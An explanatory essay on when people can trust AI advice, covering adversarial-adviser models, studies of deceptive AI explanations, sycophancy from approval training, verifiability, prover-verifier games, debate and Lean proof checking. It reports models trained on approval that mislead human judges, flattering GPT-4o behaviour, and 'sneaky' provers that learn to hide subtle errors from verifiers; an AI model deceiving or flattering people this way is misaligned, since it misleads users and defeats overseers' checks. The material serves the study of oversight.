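|---|---|
| 50% or less | None: ignore the adviser |
| 80% | 33% to 67% |
| 95% | 17% to 83% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

Even a recipient who is 99% sure of the adviser's good faith should treat a reported probability of 99.9% as 92%. In Dworczak and Smolin's example, a radiology program estimates the probability that a growth is malignant. The hospital uses estimates within a middle range as they are and replaces more extreme ones with the nearest end of that range. It acts on a near-certain estimate only after corroboration, such as a further test or a second reader.

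With only two possible actions and no private information, the region in between disappears, and the recipient should trust either every report or none. Suppose a bank must grant or refuse loans. Granting every application would earn £6 million on the good loans and lose £2 million on the bad ones, a profit of £4 million. An honest adviser would recommend only the good loans and earn the bank £6 million, while a hostile one would recommend only the bad loans and lose it £2 million. Following the adviser therefore guarantees an expected profit of 6α − 2(1 − α) million pounds, which exceeds £4 million only if α is above 75%. Below that, the bank does better to ignore the adviser and lend to everyone.

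If an adviser is at least as likely to be hostile as honest, its advice on a true-or-false question can be worthless. When a question has more possible answers, advice can be useful even if the adviser is less likely to be honest. With *N* possible answers and a sufficiently well-informed adviser, the recipient can sometimes benefit at any probability of honesty α above 1/*N*.

An obvious objection to the rule is that faulty AI systems seldom act to do as much harm as possible. Most errors are closer to random noise or a consistent bias, so a user who guards against an adversary gives up useful advice. The rule discounts exactly those warnings in which an honest system is nearly sure. Losing that advice is reasonable when a mistake is irreversible and a second test is cheap, but not when choosing a restaurant. The rule also assumes that α is known, and nobody has a good way to measure it.

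Checking an AI system's reports against established data is not enough to show that they are true. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) describe a risky treatment that helps 40% of patients. A doctor gives an AI system a new attribute that splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how it relates to the need for treatment. In fact, everyone in the smaller group needs the treatment and nobody in the larger group does. A misaligned system reports that two-thirds of the larger group need it and none of the smaller group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches the overall rate the doctor already knew. The doctor then treats everyone in the larger group, and none of them benefit.

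Fudenberg and Liang suggest limiting how many decisions the system can affect. If only a quarter of patients need the treatment, and the system receives an attribute that separates 1% of them from the rest, a hostile system's report can cause wrong treatment for at most that 1%. This also limits how much good an honest system can do.

### False explanations that persuade

These models describe how a rational recipient would respond. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested how people actually respond. In the study, 1,192 Americans each rated 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then received feedback from an AI system and could revise their ratings. Some saw only a verdict of "true" or "false", and others also saw an explanation. About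 half of the feedback was wrong.

The researchers made the explanations by having GPT-3, an early language model, complete sentences such as "This is TRUE because". They called an explanation deceptive if it defended the wrong verdict, regardless of intent. They kept only the better explanations, so the false ones in the experiment were close to the best that a model of that generation could produce.

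*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the preprint, covers only the headlines, with 589 participants and 11,780 observations. Its main results match the preprint's. On the five-point scale, a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72.

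Deceptive explanations also moved people's ratings further than honest ones, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. This result, which gives the paper its title, is weaker than the comparison with bare verdicts. The team had not planned the analysis, and part of the difference may come from the limits of the rating scale. Someone who correctly rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation but down by three after a deceptive one. An earlier abstract from the same team had the more cautious title *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are just as convincing as honest* (2022).

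Deceptive explanations were sometimes less persuasive when their logic was bad. The researchers called an explanation logically invalid if the verdict would not follow even if the explanation were true. For false headlines, invalid explanations produced belief ratings 0.35 points lower than valid ones. For true headlines, they found no reliable difference. Readers may therefore notice some non sequiturs, but this gives them little protection against a valid argument from a false premise.

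The trivia half of the preprint also contains a faulty example. It lists the statement "the black box in a plane is black" as true, and gives as the deceptive explanation that the box is bright orange to make it easier to find after a crash. Flight recorders are orange, so either the example contains a misprint or some participants received true information classed as deceptive, which is a good reason to rely on the headlines instead.

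The system in this experiment had no warranted credibility, since its verdicts were right about as often as a coin toss. A recipient who knew this would have ignored the verdicts, as Dworczak and Smolin's rule requires when α is one half. Participants did not know this and had no record of the system's accuracy, yet they changed their judgments substantially in response to its verdicts.

Danry and colleagues used six questions about the system's ability, benevolence and integrity to measure how credible people found it. People who trusted the system more were more easily swayed by wrong verdicts given without an explanation. Trust did not detectably change the extra effect of an explanation, so distrustful people were not clearly safer from that effect. Higher scores on a test of reflective thinking did not protect people either. Those who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a false headline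 were slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation.

### Training on approval

Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements of their answers. This training can reward agreement with what the judge already believed, as well as persuasion. Danry and colleagues name this tendency to agree, called sycophancy, as one way misleading explanations can arise without anyone wanting to mislead. It is a problem of incentives, like the financial adviser's commission, except that the bias varies by user, towards whatever each person already thinks.

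Wen and colleagues tested the incentive to persuade in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models on human approval, then gave people a few minutes to judge each of the models' answers to reading questions and programming problems. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but it made people more likely to approve wrong answers, by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 on the programs.

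A similar failure reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. Sycophancy therefore made the model seem more credible while giving users less reason to believe it, and a company that trains on such ratings will tend to reinforce it.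 The results cover models from 2025 and earlier, and rates in newer models may differ.

A user who knows about the bias can partly correct for it. Suppose a model agrees with 95% of users' right opinions and 60% of their wrong ones, and a user thinks the opinion they have given it is equally likely to be right or wrong. If the model agrees, the user's confidence in the opinion should rise only from 50% to 61%. If it disagrees, their confidence that the opinion is wrong should rise to 89%. This correction works only if the user has stated an opinion and has some idea of how often the model agrees with wrong ones. Asking without revealing a view gives the model less to agree with.

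## Verifiability: checking an answer without solving the problem

Someone who knows nothing about an adviser's record or incentives may still be able to check its answer. One multiplication was enough to check the anonymous note reading "83 × 97". The patient with the headache has no such way to check the chatbot's advice, because only a doctor or a scan could establish that lying down is safe. After seeing a doctor, the patient no longer needs the chatbot's reasons.

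*In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, argues that rationales improve decisions only to the extent that they help people check the answer. Its standard is complementary performance, where a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a person 70%. A rationale that persuades the person to copy every answer raises their accuracy by 20 points, but the two together do no better than the AI alone.

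### Fok and Weld's argument

The argument has four premises.

1. To outdo the AI, a person must replace some of its wrong answers with right ones. To outdo their own unaided work, they must accept right answers that they would not have found.
2. A rationale helps with this only so far as it lets the person verify the answer. Without that, the person can trust the AI blindly, ignore it, or solve the whole problem.
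3. Most rationales describe how the system reached its answer, for instance by listing the factors that weighed most. That does not establish that the answer is right.
4. Most tasks allow no cheap check, whatever the rationale. At a bail hearing, nobody can verify a prediction that the defendant will reoffend.

It follows that rationales will rarely produce complementary performance.

When people can verify answers, even an inaccurate AI is useful. Fok and Weld imagine one that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but gives rationales that immediately show whether each answer is right. People accept the right answers and classify the remaining images themselves. Someone who is 80% accurate alone then reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, and someone who is 50% accurate reaches 55%. This assumes the AI is no more likely to be right on images the person finds easy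 than on others.

Whether a reader can use a rationale to check an answer depends on the question as well as on the form of the rationale. Suppose an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence saying so in a trusted encyclopaedia. Reading that sentence is enough to confirm the answer. But suppose an AI calls a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The review does contain that praise, but it ends by calling the film terrible. A reader has to read the whole review to find that out, which is the task the AI was meant to save them.

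A rationale that doesn't prove an answer right might still expose a mistake. If a program diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has reason to doubt the diagnosis. Fok and Weld think this seldom helps, because systems often make mistakes for reasons that look sensible. A system can also be right for a bad reason, so a doctor who spots the bad reason may reject a correct diagnosis. A doctor who avoids that error still has to make the diagnosis from scratch.

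People can choose well among answers they cannot verify, so the second premise is too strong if it rules this out. Fok and Weld mention photographers who override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it fails there. People can also compare their own confidence with the AI's. If each tends to be unsure where the other is right, following whichever is more confident works better than always following either one. But neither method needs a rationale, because people learn when a system fails by using it, and a confidence score is a single number.

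### Mazes and certificates

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. Asked whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit, the AI answers "yes" and draws one. Checking the path takes time proportional to its length, while solving the maze may mean exploring many dead ends. A person can quickly confirm correct answers and save their effort for mazes where the drawn path runs through a wall.

The drawn path resembles what computer scientists call a certificate, a piece of evidence that lets someone check an answer much faster than they could find it. For example, someone might want to know whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match. Trying every colouring takes exponentially long, since each extra point triples the number of possibilities, but anyone can check a proposed colouring by looking once at each link. The class of problems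 called NP consists of yes-or-no questions like this one, in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. The analogy is loose because a computer can also solve a maze quickly, but a person needs much less effort to check a path than to find one.

These certificates can prove a "yes" answer but not a "no". If the AI's path crosses a wall, the maze may still have a way through, just as a valid colouring may exist even if the AI's is faulty. The person has learned only that the AI's evidence is bad, and still has to search the maze. To prove a "no", the AI would need different evidence, such as an unbroken wall between the entrance and the exit.

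A small change to the question can make the same rationale useless for checking the answer. Suppose the maze has three exits and the person wants the nearest. A path to one exit shows that it can be reached, but not that the others are further away. Fok and Weld predict that showing a path to the recommended exit would not produce complementary performance, but that showing the shortest paths to all three would. They did not test this. In a maze with loops, the person would also need assurance that each path was the shortest.

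Psychologists have seen a similar pattern in groups. According to Fok and Weld, Laughlin and Ellis found in 1986 that a group can solve a mathematical problem if one member has the right answer and can demonstrate it to the others. On questions of taste or judgement, no member can demonstrate that an answer is right, so the group has to rely on agreement.

### The evidence from earlier experiments

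Fok and Weld support the theory with 29 comparisons from 25 papers. For each comparison, they state whether the rationale enabled verification and whether the people and the AI achieved complementary performance.

| Tasks | Comparisons | Enables verification | Complementary performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions about people or prices, such as reoffending, income or share prices | 10 | No | No |
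| Classification, such as fake reviews, fraud or images | 9 | No | No |
| Treating sepsis; questions about long documents | 2 | No | No |
| Sentiment of reviews; logic questions; images shown with similar examples | 3 | No | Doubtful |
| Quiz trivia; questions about Wikipedia; mazes; two sets of multiple-choice questions with an interactive assistant | 5 | Yes | Yes |

In the doubtful cases, people and AI together beat either alone, even when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) re-examines one of these experiments, by Bansal and colleagues, which used logic questions from the American law school admission test. Explanations helped people when the AI was right and harmed them when it was wrong, with no observable improvement overall. These results fit the claim that a rationale adds nothing unless it allows a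 check, but they also show that complementary performance is possible without a rationale.

The two columns match except in the doubtful cases. How much this supports the theory depends on whether Fok and Weld judged verifiability independently of the results. In their main text, they give no procedure for this and mention no raters who were unaware of the results. They also describe verifiability as a matter of degree, but the table allows only "yes" or "no". For example, they note that a line covering 90% of the path through a maze would still save most of the work.

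Two studies that used similar questions show why verification matters. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long text wrote convincing arguments for a right and a wrong answer. The arguments did not help people who had not read the whole text choose between the answers, and Fok and Weld class them as not enabling verification. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people chatted with an unreliable language model about multiple-choice questions, some of them on long texts with a time limit. They did substantially better than the model did alone and better than they did unaided, and Fok and Weld class this as enabling verification.

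The two experiments may really differ, because a reader can ask a chatbot to quote the relevant passage but cannot question a written argument. Adding a round of counter-arguments does not make up for that, as the same group found in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Still, someone who did not know the results could reasonably have classed the two experiments together. The gains Bowman and colleagues report are also relative to the model alone and to unaided people, not to people who saw only the model's answers. The chat may therefore have added no more than the explanations did in the doubtful cases.

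Even a clear "yes" in the table can leave out mixed results. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020), an early version of the paper behind the Wikipedia entry, tested more than 500 people with passages, single sentences or written summaries as evidence. The evidence helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but it could also mislead them into accepting wrong ones.

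### Changing the cost of a check

Experimenters can avoid having to judge verifiability after the fact by setting how much effort a check takes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies that did this with mazes, with 731 online participants in total. Each maze had four possible exits, but only one was real. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. When the AI was wrong, the path it gave went through a wall. Participants practised with feedback and then worked without it. The main measure was the rate of overreliance.

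A highlighted path reduced overreliance only when the maze was hard. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the answer. In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the path made no detectable difference, although the researchers had predicted one at 25 by 25.

The form of the explanation mattered as well. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contain the same information as a highlighted path, but people have to trace them through the maze one step at a time. They worked no better than giving the answer alone, at any maze size. In a small exploratory study on the hardest mazes, the highlighted line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. Each saw only three wrong answers, so the result rests on 45 decisions.

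As expected, people also accepted fewer wrong answers when they were paid more for correct ones. On hard mazes, 114 people earned one cent for each correct answer in one half of the study and 50 cents in the other. In the last study, 76 people could give up some of their pay to get an explanation along with the answer. They gave up more for highlights on medium mazes than on easy ones, and more for highlights than for written directions.

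Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice. People skip a check when it takes nearly as much effort as the task, and make it when it is easy or when mistakes matter more. The experiments are stronger evidence for this than for complementary performance, which Fok and Weld's table marks "yes", because the planned tests concerned overreliance. An unplanned analysis found that highlights improved accuracy on hard mazes, but only compared with showing the AI's answer alone.

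The explanations were also unrealistically good. A path was valid exactly when the answer was right, so participants could safely reject any answer whose path crossed a wall. Real systems sometimes give bad reasons for right answers. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Vasconcelos says that developers have few techniques for producing explanations that people can check with much less work than doing the task themselves.

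In a more realistic test, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026, *To Believe or Not To Believe*) asked 162 people to judge an AI's answers to questions about science articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third had an explanation from a language model instructed to justify the answer. The acceptance rates below are calculated from each group's overall accuracy and acceptance.

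| What people could consult | Seconds per judgement | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | about 91% | about 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | about 84% | about 19% |
| Explanation | 25 | about 98% | about 60% |

The paragraphs made checking faster without making people more likely to accept wrong answers, as the theory predicts for evidence that people can compare with the answer. People checked even faster with the explanation, but mostly because it led them to accept nearly every answer. Overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups, since the explanation group's success on right answers partly offset its extra mistakes on wrong ones. However, people given the paragraphs rejected more right answers, perhaps when the extract lacked the detail they needed. On answers that summarised or listed several points, people with the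 full article were more accurate than those with the explanation.

### When a check is worth making

These results suggest a rule for when to check. Let *q* be the chance that the AI's answer is wrong, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer, *c* the effort of checking the answer and *s* the effort of solving the problem oneself, with *L*, *c* and *s* in the same unit, such as minutes. Assume that a check always reveals a mistake and that the person's own solution is always right.

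- Accepting the answer unchecked costs *qL* on average.
- Checking costs *c* every time, plus *s* whenever the answer turns out to be wrong, which comes to *c* + *qs* on average.
- Solving the problem from the start costs *s*.

Checking is better than accepting unchecked when *c* + *qs* is less than *qL*, or

*c* < *q*(*L* − *s*).

Suppose a check takes 3 minutes, a wrong answer costs 50 and solving the problem takes 10.

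| Chance of error | Accept unchecked | Check | Solve alone | Cheapest choice | Mistakes that get through, per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4 | 10 | Check | 0 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 3.5 | 10 | Accept unchecked | 50 |

The user stops checking answers when the error rate falls below 3/40, or 7.5%. The better AI saves the user 1.5 minutes per answer, but 50 mistakes in every 1,000 answers now get through, where none did before. Accepting answers unchecked is still a sensible strategy, even though some of its outcomes are bad. A rationale that cut the time for a check to one minute would lower the threshold to 2.5%, and the user would go back to catching every mistake. A proof that a computer can check brings that time close to zero.

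The rule also explains why explanations made no difference on easy mazes. Checking beats solving the problem alone only if *c* is less than (1 − *q*)*s*. If solving the problem takes two minutes and checking the answer takes three, there is no reason to check. But a wrong answer about the headache may be fatal, so calling a nurse line is worthwhile even if the chatbot is very rarely wrong.

Real checks miss some mistakes. If a check catches a share *d* of them, it is worth doing when *c* is less than *qd*(*L* − *s*). In the example, a check that finds half the mistakes is not worth three minutes, even at an error rate of 10%. *d* may also fall as the AI improves, because human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare things, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out. It also warns that people may use AI to produce more work for others to check. If applications to an agency triple while better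 screening halves the error rate, the number of harmful approvals rises by half.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who chooses how long to check an answer. If there is a mistake, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*), where *κ* is the average time needed to find one. A sensible worker stops when another minute is no longer worth it, which in the notation used above is when the chance of a remaining mistake has fallen to *κ*/(*L* − *s*). With *κ* at 5 minutes, *L* at 600 and *s* at 10, that is 0.85%. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the worker checks for about 12 minutes, and if it is wrong 1% of the time, for less than one. Either way, 0.85% of the finished work contains a mistake. A more accurate AI therefore saves time without improving quality until its error rate falls below 0.85%, when the worker stops checking. Faster checks do improve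 quality, which Lijo presents as a formal version of Fok and Weld's claim.

Both rules require the user to know the error rate. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.85%, someone would have to check 352 answers of the same kind and find no mistakes. Lijo also tested the effect of misjudging the rate, using an AI model as the worker. The model reviewed briefs containing nine figures from company filings. When Lijo told it that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they did, it checked seven fewer figures than when it knew the true rate, and it let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The result does not show how people would behave. The model also tended to check either everything or nothing, which is closer to the simple rule than to Lijo's.

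An employer who bears the loss from a mistake may want more checking than the worker who does it. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), which extends work by Bastani and Cachon, proves that paying people only for the accuracy of the final result becomes prohibitively expensive as AI improves, because a check changes the result only when the AI is wrong. If a worker values the effort of a check at $3 and the check catches every mistake, checking is worthwhile for the worker only when the bonus for a correct result exceeds $30 if the AI errs one time in ten, or $300 if it errs one time in a hundred.

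### Hints on harder questions

The largest recent test of complementary performance found very little of it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared 420 people with GPT-5-mini on questions that involved expert knowledge, fact-finding, long texts or spotting a deceptive AI. On 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the majority human answer was right 49.9% of the time. A program that chose between the human and model answers according to their confidence was right 69.3% of the time, a gain that was not statistically significant. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence did not reliably identify those questions.

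The researchers then gave new participants hints on the questions where the model was least confident. Each hint gave the model's two most likely answers and a short explanation of each. The test set had 122 of these questions, and people's accuracy on them rose from 28.4% without hints to 38.3% with them. The model alone scored 37.7%, so people with hints beat it by less than one question.

About two-thirds of the gain came from questions that the model had answered correctly. Hints raised people's accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9% on those questions and from 19.3% to 24.6% on the ones the model got wrong, though the second increase may be due to chance. People adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

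Xu and colleagues read through the questions and attributed the difference between good and bad results to how much work it takes to check a suggestion. Suggestions helped with long stories, because readers knew what to look for. They also helped when they were nearly right and easy to correct. They did harm on tedious problems, such as deciding whether a long chain of nested true-or-false statements is true. A careful person can solve such a problem alone, but checking the model's answer takes the same work, and participants tended to take the suggestion as a shortcut. On some other questions, people overlooked a right answer because it was the second suggestion.

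This explanation fits the cost rule, but Xu and colleagues arrived at it after seeing the results and did not time the checks, so it has the same weakness as Fok and Weld's table. The participants also were not experts, and a chemist might easily check a chemistry answer that other people can only accept or reject.

The study also tested a way to make checks smaller. The model split each question into parts, answered them, and asked people to help with those it was unsure of. On a few dozen questions, this helped with chains of facts that people could look up one at a time, and with long stories. It failed on every question about deception. In one conversation, an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click on a malicious link while giving gardening advice. The model split the conversation into ten questions about such things as weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. A person could have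 checked all ten answers without considering whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

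## Ways to make hard answers checkable

Most answers to hard questions can't be checked by tracing a path or multiplying two factors. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how someone with little computing power can get reliable answers from a powerful source that may be lying. AI researchers are now trying to apply these ideas to language models.

The central idea is the interactive proof, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, and separately Babai, introduced in 1985. A prover makes a claim, and a verifier who could not settle it alone asks questions, some of them chosen at random, before accepting or rejecting it. A good procedure is complete, meaning that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted, and sound, meaning that no prover, however clever, can get a false claim accepted except with a small probability.

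### Two scarves and a coin

Suppose a colour-blind person owns two scarves that look identical to them, and an AI system with a camera claims that the colours differ. The person can test the claim without seeing the colours.

1. The person holds up one scarf in each hand.
2. Out of the camera's sight, they toss a coin and swap the scarves if it lands heads.
3. They hold the scarves up again and ask whether they swapped them.

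If the scarves differ in colour, the system can answer correctly every time. If they are identical, it can only guess, with a one-in-two chance of being right each time.

| Rounds | Chance that a false claim passes every round |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 0.0001% |

These figures give the chance that a false claim passes, which differs from the chance that a claim is false once it has passed. If the person initially put the chance that the scarves differed at one in a thousand, ten correct answers would raise it to about 51%, and twenty to 99.9%. The guarantee also depends on keeping the coin toss secret. A mirror behind the person would let the system pass even if the scarves were identical.

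At the end, the person has excellent evidence that the colours differ but doesn't know what they are, so the exchange provides verifiability with almost no explainability.

Interaction also lets a weak verifier check "no" answers that have no known short certificate. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, proved that a verifier who can ask random questions can check the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. For example, the verifier can check that a network has no valid three-colouring, or which player can force a win in many board games.

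These results apply only to questions with an exact mathematical form. For other questions, researchers have tried to keep as much of the guarantee as they can.

### Training a model to write for a weaker checker

One approach is to train a model to write solutions that a weaker model can judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model in the ordinary way, rewarding it only for right answers to school mathematics problems. This made its solutions harder for people with limited time to check. The researchers then trained two models from the GPT-4 family against each other on problems with known answers.

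1. The smaller model, the verifier, learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. The larger model, the prover, learns two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for solutions that are right and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.
3. The verifier trains again on solutions from all the rounds so far, and the cycle repeats.

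The helpful role trains for completeness, and the sneaky role pushes the verifier towards soundness. Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People under time pressure also became better at judging the helpful solutions, even though only a small model had judged solutions during training. But they became worse at judging the sneaky ones, whose mistakes had grown subtler, so the method also produces a model skilled at hiding errors.

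Solutions that were easier to check were also right less often. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the accuracy in the 2024 experiment as about 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be right. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that checking a solution takes 3 minutes, solving the problem takes 10, and a wrong answer is as bad as losing 50 minutes. Accepting the 80% model's answers unchecked then loses an average of 0.2 × 50 = 10 minutes per problem. Checking the 60% model's answers, and solving the problems it gets wrong, takes an average of 3 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 minutes. The less accurate model is the better choice here, assuming that readers catch every mistake in its solutions and cannot check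 the other model's at all.

Kim and Lee tried to make solutions checkable without losing accuracy by dividing the work between two models. They trained one, the solver, only to be right. They trained the other, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solution in a form that a verifier can check while keeping the same answer. With small open models on school mathematics, the solver alone was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%. A single model trained in roughly the older way was right 22.3% of the time, though part of that gap may be because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee noticed that the translations became shorter and better structured, but did not test whether people find them easier to check.

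A translated solution may not reflect the reasoning that produced the answer, because the model that wrote it did not find the answer. A reader may still be able to use it to check the answer.

Both experiments used problems with known answers. This is a serious limitation because the method is meant for questions that nobody can yet answer. Soundness is also limited to the provers that the verifier trained against, so a verifier that withstands one family of models may fail against a stronger one.

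### Debate before a judge

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two models defend different answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. The models take turns arguing and replying, the judge picks a winner, and training rewards each model for winning. This gives each model a reason to point out flaws in the other's argument, so the judge doesn't have to find them.

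Suppose two models disagree about the total of 1,024 invoices. The judge asks each for the total of the first 512 and of the last 512. Because their overall totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half, and the judge splits that half in the same way. After ten such steps a single invoice remains, and the judge reads it. If one model has been honest throughout, the judge can see that the other gave the wrong amount for that invoice.

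Debate experiments have mostly used questions about a long story that the debaters can read and the judge cannot. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had people argue both sides. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after questioning a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate, compared with 60% without any arguments, and weaker models acting as judges reached 76%, compared with 48%.

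These results are much better than those of Parrish and colleagues, whose written arguments did not help readers, possibly because the judges in Michael's experiment could question the debaters over several rounds. But the comparison with a single adviser favours debate, because most real advisers are right more than half the time. Kirchner and colleagues also point out that debaters in these experiments had the advantage of seeing the text, and that much of their evidence was verified quotation. A judge can confirm a quotation more easily than a step of hard reasoning. Kenton and colleagues tried debate on a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), and it beat the single adviser on all of them. But on tasks such as mathematics, where the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, it did not consistently beat a judge working alone.

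Debate can also fail when a dishonest model splits a false claim into hundreds of plausible steps. The honest model may correctly reject the conclusion but be unable to find the flawed step, so the dispute never narrows to something the judge can check. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. The invoice example avoids this problem only because an honest model can easily add up any part of the pile.

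Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One model breaks the claim into steps, and the other estimates the probability that each step is correct instead of finding the faulty one. The first model must then challenge one of these estimates, and the debate moves to that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest model can win with about as much computation as its opponent, provided small errors in the probabilities don't change the overall answer. That condition excludes some long arguments in which the conclusion depends entirely on one fragile step. The proof doesn't show how language models would behave in such a debate.

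### Formal proof

In formal proof, a program replaces the judge. Someone writes the claim in a language with exact rules, a model writes the proof in the same language, and the program checks every step. If a step fails, the model gets an error message and can try again. The most widely used language for this is Lean, which is used with Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks the proofs.

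Lean's kernel rejects a faulty proof even if it looks right. One faulty proof in Ananthula and Kumarappan's test set uses the rule that *a* × *b* = *b* × *a* to justify *a* + *b* = *b* + *a*. Someone skimming it might accept it, because both rules are true and look alike. Lean rejects it because the cited rule is about multiplication, not addition.

AI systems have become good at writing such proofs. The timeline of Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, includes Google DeepMind's silver-medal performance at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also lists AxiomProver's solutions to 8 of the 12 problems in the Putnam competition, a hard exam for American and Canadian undergraduates. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), OpenAI had fully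 formulated the solution in Lean.

Formal proof has nearly perfect soundness, since an invalid proof can pass only if the checker has a fault. Completeness is harder to achieve in practice, because a model may fail to find a proof of a true claim. Its failure doesn't show that the claim is false. The checker doesn't check any ordinary prose that the model supplies with the proof, so the prose can be wrong even when the proof is right.

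### Seventeen million lines

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a striking example of a result that is verifiable without being explainable. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It concerns the zeta function, which takes complex numbers (numbers with a real and an imaginary part) as input. According to the conjecture, every input at which the function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from a known series of exceptions. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude, as a collection of Lean files instead of an ordinary paper. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives its length as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files.

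The communities around Lean and Mathlib certified the proof the next day. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they ran several independent checkers on an exported copy, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Two of the checkers have themselves been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. HeadTopics reports that one of these, con-leche, took about 3 minutes and 15 seconds. The checks also showed that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

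Nobody has to trust Claude or Anthropic to accept this result. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains why using one computer to check another isn't circular. Language models are statistical, while a proof checker mechanically applies fixed rules. Programmers have also written versions of the checker's kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to affect all of them.

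Lean's check shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to judge whether the statement means what they think it means. Suppose someone misdefined the zeta function so that it never equalled zero. The sentence "every zero has real part 1/2" would then be true simply because there are no zeros, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

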